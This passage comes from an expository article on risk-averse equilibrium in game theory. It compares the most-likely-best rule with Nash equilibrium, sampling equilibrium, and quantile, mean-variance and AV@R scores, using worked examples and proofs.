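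4. Player 1 plays D. L pays 1 or 6 and R pays 2 or 12. L wins only when it pays 6 and R pays 2, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

The other action's probability is one minus each of these. Together they form the probability matrix, with player 1's entry first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0.76, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.60 |
| D | 0.24, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.72 |

Player 1's entries are higher for U in both columns, and player 2's are higher for R in both rows. The only equilibrium, pure or mixed, is therefore (U,R), where both players get 3 for certain. In the mean game, (U,R) is not an equilibrium, and the two pure Nash equilibria have average payoffs of 4 and 5. Players with constant relative risk aversion of r = 2 also reach (U,R), but by weighing the sizes of the payoffs. Under the most-likely-best rule, player 1 would still choose U against R even if the 12 were 12,000.

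The matrix depends only on which of two payoffs is larger, so replacing every payoff x by √x, ln x or any other increasing function of x leaves the matrix unchanged. An analyst therefore does not need to know the players' utility functions, which removes one of the main difficulties of the classical approach. The players still have to know the payoff distributions and that the others follow the same rule.

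However, the analyst now needs to know how the payoffs of a player's different actions move together, which doesn't matter under expected payoffs. Suppose that a good market lifts both U and D when player 2 plays L, so that 7 always comes with 6 and 2 with 1. Then U always wins, and the 0.76 becomes 1. If instead D pays 6 only when U pays 2, the 0.76 falls to 0.6. Such dependence can change the equilibrium in some games, but not in the running example, because U's chance against L is never below 0.6 and L's chance against D is never above 0.4. Yekkehkhany and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Autonomous Vehicles in Stochastic Congestion Games*, allow dependent payoffs, since a traffic jam on a shared road slows every route that uses it.

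### Why an equilibrium exists

Suppose player 2 plays L with probability q. Either player 2 plays L and U turns out better, or player 2 plays R and U turns out better. Adding the two cases gives 0.76q + 0.7(1 − q). This is the law of total probability, and it works in the same way for any number of players and actions:

P(a turns out best) = Σ σ(b) · p(a, b), summed over the others' action profiles b,

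where σ(b) is the probability that the others play b. The expected payoff in the mean game has the same form, with means in place of the probabilities p(a, b). If the player also mixes, the chance of having chosen the best action is the average of the actions' chances, weighted by how often the player uses each.

So a player who wants the best chance of picking the action that turns out best behaves like someone maximizing expected payoff in an ordinary game whose payoffs are the numbers p(a, b). The RAEs of the original game are the Nash equilibria of this new game, which is how Yekkehkhany's dissertation describes them. Nash's theorem guarantees that a finite game has at least one.

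The 2020 paper gives a longer proof that checks Kakutani's four conditions directly. The set of strategy profiles is the same as in Nash's proof, and a best response always exists for the same reason. The set of best responses is convex because the paper defines it as all mixtures of the best actions. The paper proves the closed graph condition by contradiction. If a sequence of best responses approached a strategy that used an inferior action, that action would already have been inferior shortly before the limit, because the probabilities change continuously with the others' mixtures, and no best response could have used it. The paper attributes this continuity to the payoffs having continuous distributions, but the formula above is continuous in the mixtures whatever the payoffs are. The result therefore also holds for games with only a few possible payoffs, like the running example.

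Neither proof shows how to find an equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) call Nash's "famously nonconstructive" in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. Yekkehkhany and colleagues search for an equilibrium by guessing which actions each player uses. The actions a player uses must all have the same probability of turning out best, and no unused action may have a higher one. With N players, these conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities of degree N − 1, so they are linear for two players.

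### A game with a mixed equilibrium

The paper's second example keeps the gamble at (U,L) but makes the other cells safe. Each player gets 2 with probability 0.6 or 7 with probability 0.4 at (U,L), 3 at (U,R) and (D,L), and 1 at (D,R). In the mean game, U is better than D for player 1 whatever player 2 does (4 against 3, and 3 against 1). The same is true of L for player 2, so (U,L) is the only Nash equilibrium. The probability matrix looks quite different:

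| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 0.6 |
| D | 0.6, 1 | 0, 0 |

When player 2 plays L, D gives player 1 a certain payoff of 3, which is higher than the payoff from U 60% of the time, so (U,L) is not an RAE. Both (U,R) and (D,L) are RAEs. To find the mixed equilibrium, let σ be the probability that player 1 plays U. L then turns out better than R for player 2 with probability 0.4σ + 1·(1 − σ) = 1 − 0.6σ. Player 2 is indifferent when this equals one half, which gives σ = 5/6. By symmetry, player 2 plays L with probability 5/6.

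The most-likely-best rule turns a game with an obvious solution into a coordination problem. Both players would like the certain 3, which they get if exactly one of them gives up the gamble. If both give it up, they end up at (D,R) and get 1 each, which happens with probability 1/36 in the mixed equilibrium. Each player's average payoff in the mixed equilibrium is about 3.64, compared with 3 in the pure RAEs and 4 in the Nash equilibrium.

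### More than two actions

With three or more actions, the rule compares all the actions at once, since comparing them in pairs can fail to produce a best one. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) describes three dice that beat one another in a cycle, each with probability 5/9. For example, die A could carry the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B 1, 6 and 8, and die C 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When all three are rolled together, A and B each have a 10/27 probability of showing the highest number, and C has 7/27. With finitely many actions, at least one always has the highest such probability, so the player always has a best response.

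Comparing all the actions at once can also separate actions that tie in pairwise comparisons. Yekkehkhany and Nagi consider a network with a middle route and two outer routes. When everybody takes the middle route, each of its two links takes about 0.5 or about 1.5, with equal probability. Each outer route shares one of these links and has another link that takes about 1. All three routes take 2 on average, and the middle route is faster than each outer route exactly half the time. But it is the fastest of the three only when both of its links are fast, which has probability 1/4. Each outer route is the fastest with probability 3/8, so a driver who follows the most-likely-best rule leaves the middle route.

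Yekkehkhany and colleagues define dominance through the same probabilities. One action strictly dominates another if it has a higher probability of turning out best against every action profile of the other players. Its probability is then also higher against every mixture, because the probabilities against a mixture are weighted averages. A dominated action is therefore never a best response, so the analyst can delete it and look for dominated actions among the rest.

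Deleting a dominated row is safe only if the remaining entries of the matrix keep their old values. Suppose a player chooses among the three dice and nobody else affects the result. A and B both dominate C. Deleting C's row leaves A and B tied at 10/27, so any mixture of them is a best response. If the player instead recalculates the entries without C, A beats B with probability 5/9 and becomes the only best response. The recalculated game has different equilibria, even though the player would never choose C.

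### Ties

Independent payoffs drawn from continuous distributions tie with probability zero. Discrete payoffs can tie, and if every tied action counts as a winner, the actions' probabilities of winning add up to more than one. In the paper's example, X pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, Y always pays 1, and Z pays 1 or 2 with equal probability. The probability of paying at least as much as both other actions is 0.6 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.9 for Z, which adds up to 1.9. The paper's proposed solution is to break ties at random, so that an action gets half a win if it shares first place with one other action and a third if it shares with two. The probabilities are then 17/60, 8/60 and 35/60, which add up to one.

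With two actions, these conventions always give the same ranking, because a tie adds the same amount to both scores. With three actions, the rankings can differ. Suppose A pays 3 with probability 0.55 and 1 otherwise, B always pays the same as A, and C pays 2 for certain. If ties count as full wins, A and B score 0.55 and C scores 0.45. If A and B split their wins, they score 0.275 each and C ranks first. Without B, A would beat C under either convention. An analyst who breaks ties at random should therefore check that no option is listed twice.

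Either convention produces a fixed matrix of numbers, so Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium.

### Drawing the others' moves separately

Under RAE, a player compares the payoffs of their actions against the same move by the opponent. If player 2 plays L, for example, player 1 compares the payoffs of U and D against L. In an appendix, Yekkehkhany and colleagues consider a variant, RAE₂, in which the opponent's move is drawn separately for each action. Player 1 then compares the payoff of U in one round with the payoff of D in another, where player 2 may have made a different move.

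In the second example, suppose player 1 plays U with probability σ in both rounds. There are four cases:

- Player 1 plays U in both rounds (probability σ²). L's gamble beats R's 3 with probability 0.4.
- Player 1 plays U in the round with L and D in the round with R (probability σ(1 − σ)). L's gamble beats R's 1 for certain.
- Player 1 plays D in the round with L and U in the round with R (probability σ(1 − σ)). Both actions pay about 3, so L wins half the time.
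- Player 1 plays D in both rounds (probability (1 − σ)²). L's 3 beats R's 1 for certain.

The total is 1 − 0.5σ − 0.1σ². Setting it equal to one half gives σ = (√45 − 5)/2, or about 0.854, instead of 5/6 (about 0.833).

The difference is small here, but the variant is harder to analyze. The σ² term makes the probability nonlinear in the other player's mixture, so the RAE₂ equilibria are not the Nash equilibria of the probability matrix. Dominance is also harder to check, because the analyst has to consider every combination of moves the opponent could make in the separate rounds. The longer existence proof still applies, because it requires only that probabilities change continuously and that best responses include all mixtures of the best actions, and both remain true.

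The paper favors the original definition because the opponent in a one-shot game moves only once. If player 1 plays U with probability 0.854, then in any one round L beats R with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.854, or 48.8%, so player 2 should strictly prefer R. The variant, which uses separate draws, better describes a commuter who compares Monday's trip on one road with Tuesday's trip on another. In the running example, (U,R) is still the only equilibrium under the variant, because U's probability of winning is always above 0.63 and L's is always below 0.42.

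### Winning more often and earning more

To compare RAE with Nash equilibrium, Yekkehkhany and colleagues simulated a third game, whose payoffs depend on a number a. In each cell, the two players' payoffs again have the same distribution.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 with probability 0.6, a with 0.4 | 3 for certain |
| D | 3 for certain | 2 with probability 0.7, a + 2 with 0.3 |

The Nash equilibria change as a grows. Up to a = 3.33 they are (U,R), (D,L) and a mixed one. Between 3.33 and 6, the only one is (D,R). Above 6 they are (U,L), (D,R) and a mixed one. For every a, the RAEs are (U,R), (D,L) and a mixed one. Once a is well above 3, the players choose U and L with probability 2/3 each in the mixed RAE, and raising a further does not change this.

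The experiment ran a million rounds for each value of a. Each round was played with both an RAE and a Nash equilibrium, to measure how often one of the players got more from the RAE. The paper concludes that a player is more likely to get the higher payoff under RAE in a single round.

The result is easy to check by hand for the pure equilibria. A pure RAE gives a certain payoff of 3. The Nash equilibrium (D,R) gives 2 with probability 0.7, so when a is above 3.33 the RAE gives more in 70% of rounds. The abstract of the journal version reports the same figure, a 70% chance of a higher payoff "in certain cases". The RAE gives more than (U,L) in 60% of rounds.

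The advantage does not extend to all the mixed equilibria. At a = 12, each player chooses U or L with probability 0.52 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, compared with 2/3 in the mixed RAE. If the two equilibria are played independently, the RAE gives the higher payoff in only about 48% of rounds, with ties split evenly. The definition allows this because an RAE gives each player the best chance of having chosen well against what the others do in that equilibrium, and the others play differently in the Nash equilibrium.

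Even where the RAE wins more often, its average payoff can be much lower. At a = 12, (D,R) gives 2 with probability 0.7 and 14 with probability 0.3, an average of 5.6. The RAE always gives 3, so it is ahead by 1 in 70% of rounds and behind by 11 in the other 30%, for an average of 2.6 less. Each unit added to a widens this average gap by 0.3, although the RAE still wins 70% of the time.

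## When the most-likely-best rule agrees with Nash equilibrium

RAE and Nash equilibrium disagree in the running example because some of its gambles are lopsided. The 12 at (D,R), for example, raises the average payoff a lot but occurs only 30% of the time. In games without such gambles, the two concepts often have the same pure equilibria, and in one class of games they also have the same mixed equilibria.

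### Fixed payoffs

If every payoff is fixed and no actions tie for best, an action's probability of being best against a given move is 1 if it is a best response in Nash's sense and 0 if it is not. Actions that tie for best get equal scores, however the analyst treats ties. The pure RAEs are therefore exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

Mixed equilibria can differ because the probability matrix leaves out how much a player gains by choosing well. In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favorite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they miss each other. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each goes to their own favorite with probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent between the two events. Under RAE, each wants only to match the other, so in the mixed equilibrium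 each goes to either event with probability 1/2. They then meet half the time instead of 4/9 of the time, and their average payoff is 0.75 instead of 0.67.

The difference is bigger when a player has a compromise action. Suppose T yields 10 against L and 0 against R, B yields the reverse, and M yields 9 against either. Someone who maximizes expected payoff plays M whenever the probability of L is between 0.1 and 0.9. Under the most-likely-best rule, nobody plays M, because it is not the best action against either move. An investor who follows the rule and can buy one of two stocks, or half of each, never chooses half of each, because the mixed holding cannot beat both stocks.

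### Payoffs of one or zero

The agreement is complete when every payoff is either 1 (a win) or 0 (a loss). Yekkehkhany and colleagues define the rule so that tied actions all count as best. An action that wins is then always among the best, and an action that loses is among the best only if every other action would have lost too. This gives

P(a turns out best) = P(a wins) + P(no action would have won).

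The first term is the expected payoff, and the second is the same for all of a player's actions, so only the first affects how the actions rank. The two rules therefore rank actions identically against every opposing move or mixture of moves, and the game has the same equilibria under both, including the mixed ones. This is true even if the payoffs are correlated. The election candidate who only wants to win has payoffs of this kind.

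### Symmetric noise

Suppose a player has two actions with independent payoffs, and each payoff is distributed symmetrically around its mean. The difference between the payoffs is then symmetric around the difference between the means, so the action with the higher mean comes out ahead at least half the time. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) contains a short proof for normal distributions. If A and B have means μ and standard deviations σ, then

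P(A > B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This exceeds one half exactly when A has the higher mean. In a game with two actions per player and independent normal payoffs, the pure RAEs are therefore the pure Nash equilibria of the mean game. Correlation does no harm if the payoffs are jointly normal, because their difference is still normal.

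When payoff distributions are symmetric but not bell-shaped, the most-likely-best rule can tie two actions that have different means. A gamble that pays 11 or −9 with equal probability has a mean of 1, but it beats a certain 0 only half the time, so a player who follows the rule is indifferent between them.

The mixed equilibria still differ, but they get closer as the noise grows. If every payoff in battle of the sexes has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, a player's favorite event is the better choice with probability 0.92 when the partner goes there, and the other event is the better choice with probability 0.76 when the partner goes to that one. Each player is then indifferent when the partner picks the partner's own favorite with probability 0.62, compared with 0.5 in the game without noise and 0.67 in the Nash equilibrium. With very large noise, Φ is almost a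 straight line over the relevant range, so the probabilities depend almost linearly on the mean payoffs, and the mixture approaches Nash's.

The two rules can also agree when gambles are lopsided. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given amount. Montes, Montes and De Baets (2018), in *Multivariate winning probabilities*, note that if two payoffs are independent, the dominant one wins at least half the time. In the running example, U pays 2 or 7 against L, while D pays 1 or 6 with the same probabilities. U therefore dominates D against L, and both rules favor it.

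### Committing to one action for several rounds

Yekkehkhany and colleagues also define RAE for players who meet M times but must play the same action each time, which they may pick at random at the start. Payoffs are drawn anew each round, and each player chooses the action most likely to give the highest total. An equilibrium exists for every M because the probabilities for the totals form another finite matrix.

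In the running example, two rounds are enough to change the equilibrium. Two rounds of U against R pay 6 for certain. Two rounds of D against R pay 4 if both draws are low, which has probability 0.49, and at least 14 otherwise. D therefore wins with probability 0.51. The full matrix for M = 2 is:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0.69, 0.64 | 0.49, 0.36 |
| D | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.51, 0.69 |

(U,L) and (D,R) are now equilibria and (U,R) is not, so the pure RAEs are the pure Nash equilibria of the mean game.

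Yekkehkhany and colleagues give no theorem for large M, but a standard argument supplies one. Fix the others' actions, and suppose that action a has a higher mean than action c by an amount g per round, and that the difference between their payoffs has variance v. After M rounds, a's lead has mean Mg and variance Mv. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that c has caught up is at most

Mv / (Mg)² = v / (Mg²),

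which goes to zero as M grows. The action with the highest mean therefore turns out best with a probability close to 1. Every strict pure equilibrium of the mean game, in which each player would lose by switching, is an RAE once M is large enough. A pure profile from which some player could gain in the mean game is not an RAE for large M. The bound is cautious. For D against U when player 2 plays R, g = 2 and v = 21, so the bound falls below one half only at M = 11, although D is already ahead at M = 2.

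The argument does not cover actions with equal means. If the 12 came up with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, U and D would both average 3 against R. D would be more likely than U to win for M = 7, 8 or 9, but not for M = 6 or M = 10.

The mixed equilibria do not converge to Nash's either. As M grows, the entries in the running example approach 1 and 0, and both players in the mixed RAE approach an even split, compared with a probability of 2/3 in the mean game. The payoff noise averages out over the rounds, but the opponent's choice does not, because the opponent draws an action only once.

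### Private types

Yekkehkhany and colleagues assume that players have no private information. No published theorem seems to extend RAE to private types, but the derivation is short if each player's payoffs depend on their own type and not on other players' types. Write p(a, b | t) for the probability that action a turns out best for type t when the others play b. Type t then chooses the action with the highest value of

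P(a turns out best | t) = Σ σ(b | t) · p(a, b | t), summed over the others' action profiles b,

where σ(b | t) is the probability that the others play b, given what type t knows about their types.

Before learning their type, the player wants a plan s that maximizes the overall probability of ending up with the best action. That probability is

Σ p(t) · P(s(t) turns out best | t), summed over the player's types t,

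where p(t) is the probability of type t and s(t) is the action that the plan prescribes for it. As with expected payoffs, this is a weighted sum with a separate term for each type, so the earlier proof carries over. Ex ante and interim play agree, except for types with probability zero. With finitely many types, an equilibrium always exists, because one can again treat each type as a separate player.

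Suppose again that player 1 privately sees their own payoff at (D,R) in the running example. Player 2's probabilities do not change, so player 2 still plays R. The low type knows that D would give 2 and chooses U, which gives 3 for certain. The high type knows that D would give 12 and chooses D. This is the only equilibrium, and player 1 always chooses the better action. Average payoffs are 5.7 for player 1 and 3.6 for player 2, compared with 3 each when player 1 has no private information. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the same game, both types play U, player 2 plays L, and each player averages 4.

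### Small gains and large losses

The most serious objection to the rule is that a player who follows it will accept a terrible gamble. Suppose the player can choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.1. The gamble turns out better 90% of the time, so the player takes it, even though it loses 99.1 on average. A player who is risk-averse in the usual sense would never take a gamble with a negative average. The rule would also lead a player to turn down a gamble that pays 1,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 1. A player who follows the rule but has to commit for seven rounds would refuse the first gamble, because the probability of avoiding the loss every time is only 0.48.

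The small firm in the phone market is vulnerable to this kind of gamble, because a firm that follows the rule will risk bankruptcy for even a small profit if success is more likely than not.

### Why a safe option loses to a crowd

With three or more actions, the rule can favor a risky action over a safe one with a higher mean. Suppose one action pays a certain 0.1 and two others have independent standard normal payoffs, with mean 0. The safe action beats either risky action alone with probability 0.54, but it beats both with probability only 0.54², or 0.291. Each risky action is best with probability 0.354, so a player who follows the rule chooses one of them. The safe action would need a payoff of about 0.2 to be the most likely to be best, or about 0.8 against ten independent standard normal payoffs.

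Evans, Rivest and Stark (2014), in *Leading the Field*, prove a general version. If three or more independent normal payoffs have the same mean, the higher a payoff's variance, the more likely it is to be the largest. With standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1, their formula gives probabilities of 39%, 33% and 27%, although in a comparison of any two payoffs, each is equally likely to be the larger. They use the result to explain why small schools often have the highest average test scores, because an average over few pupils varies more. For the same reason, small schools are also the most likely to have the lowest averages. A player who follows the most-likely-best rule considers an action's chance of having the highest payoff but not its chance of having the lowest.

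*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) describes a related effect in forecasting contests. In its model, a forecaster whose errors are five percentage points smaller than a rival's has about a 75% chance of beating that rival over 100 questions. But the overall winner of a large contest is not expected to be among the most accurate forecasters in the model.

### Blyth's paradox

Cherry, in *Apple Pie Paradox*, works through three independent gambles from a 1972 talk by the statistician Colin Blyth.

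| Gamble | Payoffs | Mean | Probability of being best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 for certain | 3.00 | 0.2856 |
| B | 1 with probability 0.51, 5 with 0.49 | 2.96 | 0.3822 |
| C | 2 with probability 0.56, 4 with 0.22, 6 with 0.22 | 3.32 | 0.3322 |

In pairs, A beats B with probability 0.51 and beats C with probability 0.56. But A is the best of the three only if B and C both come up low, which has probability 0.51 × 0.56 = 0.2856. A is therefore the least likely of the three to be best, even though it usually beats either rival in a pair. B has the lowest mean and usually loses to either of the others in a pair, but it is the most likely to be best of the three.

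A player who can choose only between A and B plays A. If C becomes available, the player switches to B. As with the three dice, adding an action that nobody uses can therefore change the equilibrium, which cannot happen in the mean game.

An action that is best of all with probability at least one half remains a best response when rival actions are removed, because removing rivals cannot lower that probability. Montes and colleagues prove that an action's probability of being best in a larger set never exceeds its probability of beating any one rival in a pair, so such an action also wins or ties every pairwise comparison. Adding new rivals can still displace it.

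### Correlated payoffs

Correlation between payoffs, which the mean game ignores, can greatly change an action's chance of being best. In *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order*, del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018) compare a normal variable with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 to one with mean 116 and standard deviation 20. If the two always fall at the same percentile of their own distributions, the first is higher about 5% of the time. If they are independent, it is higher about 24% of the time.

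Correlation can also reverse the choice. Suppose A pays 2, 4 or 6 and B pays 1, 3 or 5, each with probability 1/3. If the draws are independent, A pays more in 6 of the 9 equally likely cases, so a player who follows the most-likely-best rule chooses A. But if B pays 3 when A pays 2, 5 when A pays 4, and 1 when A pays 6, then B pays more two times out of three, and the same player chooses B. Either way, A averages 1 more than B and stochastically dominates it, so every expected-utility maximizer who prefers more money to less would choose A.

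This is a flaw for someone who will simply spend the money, but not for the manager who has to justify the choice to a board.

### When the aim is to have picked the winner

The rule makes the most sense for a player who earns a fixed prize for picking the best option. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) describes a fund manager who rewards a broker for choosing the portfolio that beats the others over the next year. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B always yields $3 million. C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. All three average $3 million, and their returns are independent.

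A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9, so the broker's preferences form a cycle, which violates most theories of rational choice. The statistician John Pratt objected to such preferences in 1972, and Blyth defended them.

The broker's cycle is consistent with maximizing expected utility. The broker cares about the prize, and choosing A gives a 2/3 chance of winning it when the alternative is B but only a 4/9 chance when the alternative is C, so the broker faces different gambles each time. If all three portfolios are available, A is the best choice, with a 4/9 chance of the prize. In a game where every player earns a prize of this kind, the probability matrix is the mean game, measured in prizes, so RAE and Nash equilibrium coincide. This defense of the cycle does not extend to an investor who keeps the returns, because A gives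 that investor the same gamble over money whatever the alternatives are.

Another argument for the rule is that it uses only the order of the payoffs, which del Barrio and colleagues consider desirable when comparing distributions. Blavatskyy's *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (2006) shows that, for choices between two lotteries, a preference for the most probable winner follows from three standard axioms and a less standard fourth. If only the order of the outcomes matters, the resulting formula has the structure of regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what the other choice would have given them. Axioms for pairs do not settle how to choose among three or more actions, where Blyth's paradox arises.

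Butler and Pogrebna also ran an experiment in which 100 students at the University of Warwick chose between two lotteries at a time. In one set of three lotteries, X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. About 60% of the students had cyclic preferences, but the most common cycle was Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, the reverse of the one the most-likely-best rule predicts. The students' choices are therefore evidence against consistent preferences, but they don't support this rule.

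### Equilibrium among players who try each action once

In Osborne and Rubinstein's *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (1998), players also compare single outcomes, but they know too little about the game to work out a best response. For example, someone new to a town might drive each route to work once and then keep to the fastest. In equilibrium, the probability that a player chooses an action equals the probability that the action does best in such a test. Osborne and Rubinstein call this an S(1)-equilibrium, because players sample each action once, and it is also known as a sampling equilibrium.

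Sampling equilibrium differs from RAE in two ways. Under RAE, a player uses only the actions most likely to turn out best. If one action has a 60% chance of being best and the alternative has 40%, the player always chooses the first under RAE but chooses it 60% of the time in a sampling equilibrium. The sampling player also faces a new draw of the opponent's action in each test, as in the RAE₂ variant.

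One of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples has fixed payoffs. Action a pays 2 against a and 4 against b, while action b pays 3 against a and 1 against b. Let α be the probability that the opponent plays a. The sample of a beats the sample of b if the opponent plays b in the first test, or if the opponent plays a in the first and b in the second. In equilibrium, this probability equals α:

α = (1 − α) + α(1 − α),

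so α = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. In the symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium of the same game, each player plays a with probability 0.75, and in the mixed RAE with probability 0.5.

The running example has a sampling equilibrium too, if each test includes a draw of the payoff noise. Let u be the probability of U and q the probability of L, and count a tie as half a win. Adding up the cases in the same way gives

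u = 0.7 − 0.31q + 0.37q² and q = 0.28 + 0.33u − 0.21u².

The only solution has u ≈ 0.64 and q ≈ 0.40. As in the RAE, player 1 usually plays U and player 2 usually plays R, but all four cells occur with substantial probability.

With fixed payoffs, a pure profile is a sampling equilibrium exactly when it is a strict pure Nash equilibrium. Every finite game has a sampling equilibrium, but players may use dominated actions in it. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people can each give away up to two books, which are worth 1 to the owner and 3 to the other person. Giving nothing is the dominant action, but in one sampling equilibrium people give away one book 28% of the time and two books 20% of the time. Someone who happens to receive books after giving some away concludes that giving is the better action. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational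 Players*, models how a population of such players changes over time and finds that even dynamically stable equilibria can include dominated actions. Under RAE with fixed payoffs, a player never uses a dominated action.

Sampling equilibria also depend on how the analyst lists the actions. Osborne and Rubinstein take a game with two actions and replace the first with K identical copies. Each copy pays 1 against any copy and 4 against the other action. The other action pays 3 against any copy and 2 against itself. In the sampling equilibrium, players choose the other action with probability p, where p = (1 − p)^K. This probability is 0.5 with one copy and 0.38 with two, and it approaches zero as K grows. In the symmetric Nash equilibria, p is 0.5 for every K.

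If players test each action K times and compare the totals, the sampling equilibria approach mixed Nash equilibria as K grows, because the opponent draws a new action in every test and the opponent's mixing averages out along with the other randomness. The equilibria under the M-round version of RAE do not, because the opponent draws an action once and keeps it.

Even so, sampling does not lead to every Nash equilibrium. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, T always pays 1, M pays 1 against T, 0 against M and 2 against B, and B pays 1 against T, 2 against M and 0 against B. Any mixture that gives M and B equal probability is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, including playing T for certain. But with many samples, players end up choosing T with probability close to 1/4 and M and B with probability close to 3/8 each. T has the same average payoff as the others, but players choose it only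 when the sample averages for M and B are both below 1.

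## Targets, quantiles and penalties for variance

Under the most-likely-best rule, a player may reverse their ranking of two actions because a third becomes available or because the payoffs become correlated. This cannot happen if the player scores each action using only that action's own payoff distribution. Expected payoff is one such score, and game theorists have borrowed others from finance and operations research. With some of these, a game may have no equilibrium.

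### Four scores for a gamble

A player who needs a fixed amount of money, and has little use for more, can score an action by its probability of paying at least that amount. *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* (Fiat and Papadimitriou, 2010) gives the example of someone who has to pay for a life-saving operation. Like an election candidate who only wants to win, such a player maximizes an expected payoff that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so Nash's theorem still applies.

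The quantile score of an action is the highest amount that its payoff meets or exceeds with probability at least α, a confidence level the player chooses. At α = 0.5 the score is the median payoff, and at α = 0.95 it is an amount the player has at least a 95% chance of getting or exceeding. Quantiles are closely related to targets, because an action's quantile score is at least t exactly when the action meets the target t with probability at least α.

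The mean-variance score subtracts a penalty for spread from the average:

E[X] − γ · Var(X),

where a larger γ means a stronger dislike of variance. Harry Markowitz made this trade-off the basis of portfolio theory in 1952. Insurers use a similar formula when they charge the expected claims plus a margin proportional to their variance.

Average value-at-risk (AV@R) is the average over a stated worst share of outcomes, which for payoffs means the lowest ones. If the share includes only part of an outcome's probability, only that part counts. For example, the worst 80% of the gamble at (U,L) consists of 60% at 2 and 20% at 7, which averages 3.25.

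When every payoff is a fixed number, the quantile, mean-variance and AV@R scores of a pure profile all equal the payoff itself, so the pure equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria. The scores differ when payoffs are random.

### The running example under each score

The table gives the score of each cell, which is the same for both players.

| Score | (U,L) | (U,R) | (D,L) | (D,R) | Pure equilibria |
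|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | (U,R), (D,L) |
| Probability of at least 7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | (U,L), (D,R) |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | (U,R) |
| Mean-variance, γ = 0.05 | 3.70 | 3 | 2.70 | 3.95 | (U,L), (D,R) |
| Mean-variance, γ = 0.12 | 3.28 | 3 | 2.28 | 2.48 | (U,L) |
| Mean-variance, γ = 0.2 | 2.80 | 3 | 1.80 | 0.80 | (U,R) |
| AV@R, worst 50% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | (U,R) |
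| AV@R, worst 80% | 3.25 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.25 | (U,L), (D,R) |

With a target of 3, (D,L) is an equilibrium even though both players reach the target there only 40% of the time and would be sure to reach it at (U,R). If player 2 plays L, both of player 1's actions reach the target with probability 0.4, so player 1 has no reason to switch from D.

Under the mean-variance criterion, each player maximizes the mean payoff minus γ times its variance. The gambles at (U,L) and (D,L) have variance 6, and the one at (D,R) has variance 21. If player 2 plays R, player 1 prefers D to a certain 3 only if 5 − 21γ > 3, so (D,R) stops being an equilibrium once γ exceeds 2/21 (about 0.095). If player 1 plays U, player 2 prefers L only if 4 − 6γ > 3, so (U,R) replaces (U,L) as an equilibrium once γ exceeds 1/6 (about 0.167).

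The other scores produce the same sequence of equilibria. Under AV@R, (U,R) is the pure equilibrium when players average over less than 75% of outcomes, (U,L) is between 75% and about 78%, and both (U,L) and (D,R) are pure equilibria above that. Under the quantile score, (U,R) is the pure equilibrium for α above 0.4, (U,L) is for α between 0.3 and 0.4, and both (U,L) and (D,R) are for lower α. Expected-utility players with constant relative risk aversion go through the same three stages as r falls.

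When players maximize their median payoff, there are also mixed equilibria near (U,R), because a small amount of mixing does not change the median. For example, if each player deviates from (U,R) 10% of the time, both still have a median payoff of 3 and neither can get a higher one.

γ depends on the unit of payoff. Doubling every payoff multiplies the variances by four and the means by two, which halves both thresholds. If both players have γ = 0.09, the original game has two equilibria, but it has only (U,R) when the same payoffs are expressed in a currency worth half as much. The analyst therefore has to estimate γ in the currency of the game.

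The mean-variance score ranks gambles the same way as expected utility if payoffs are normally distributed and utility is −e^(−ax), because a gamble's certainty equivalent is then its mean minus a/2 times its variance. With normal payoff noise and this utility function, the pure mean-variance equilibria for γ = a/2 are therefore the pure Nash equilibria of the game whose payoffs are the players' expected utilities.

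### When a better gamble gets a lower score

Outside that case, a mean-variance player can turn down an option that never gives less than the alternative. The gamble at (D,R) gives 2 or 12. At γ = 0.15 its score is 5 − 0.15 × 21 = 1.85, so the player prefers a certain 2. Adding a bonus x with probability p to a certain payoff lowers the score whenever γ(1 − p)x is greater than 1. The player would then give up some payoff to remove the chance of a bonus, which is hard to defend as caution.

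Quantiles and AV@R never fall when a payoff rises. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) includes this property in its definition of convex risk measures, a class that contains AV@R but not the mean-variance score.

However, some improvements in payoffs don't affect quantiles or AV@R. Under the median, or AV@R over the worst half, raising the 12 at (D,R) to 12,000 changes nothing, just as under the most-likely-best rule. The median also shares that rule's most serious flaw, because a player using it accepts a likely gain of 1 despite a 10% chance of losing 1,000. AV@R over the worst half gives that gamble a score of about −199, so a player using it refuses.

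### Chance-constrained games

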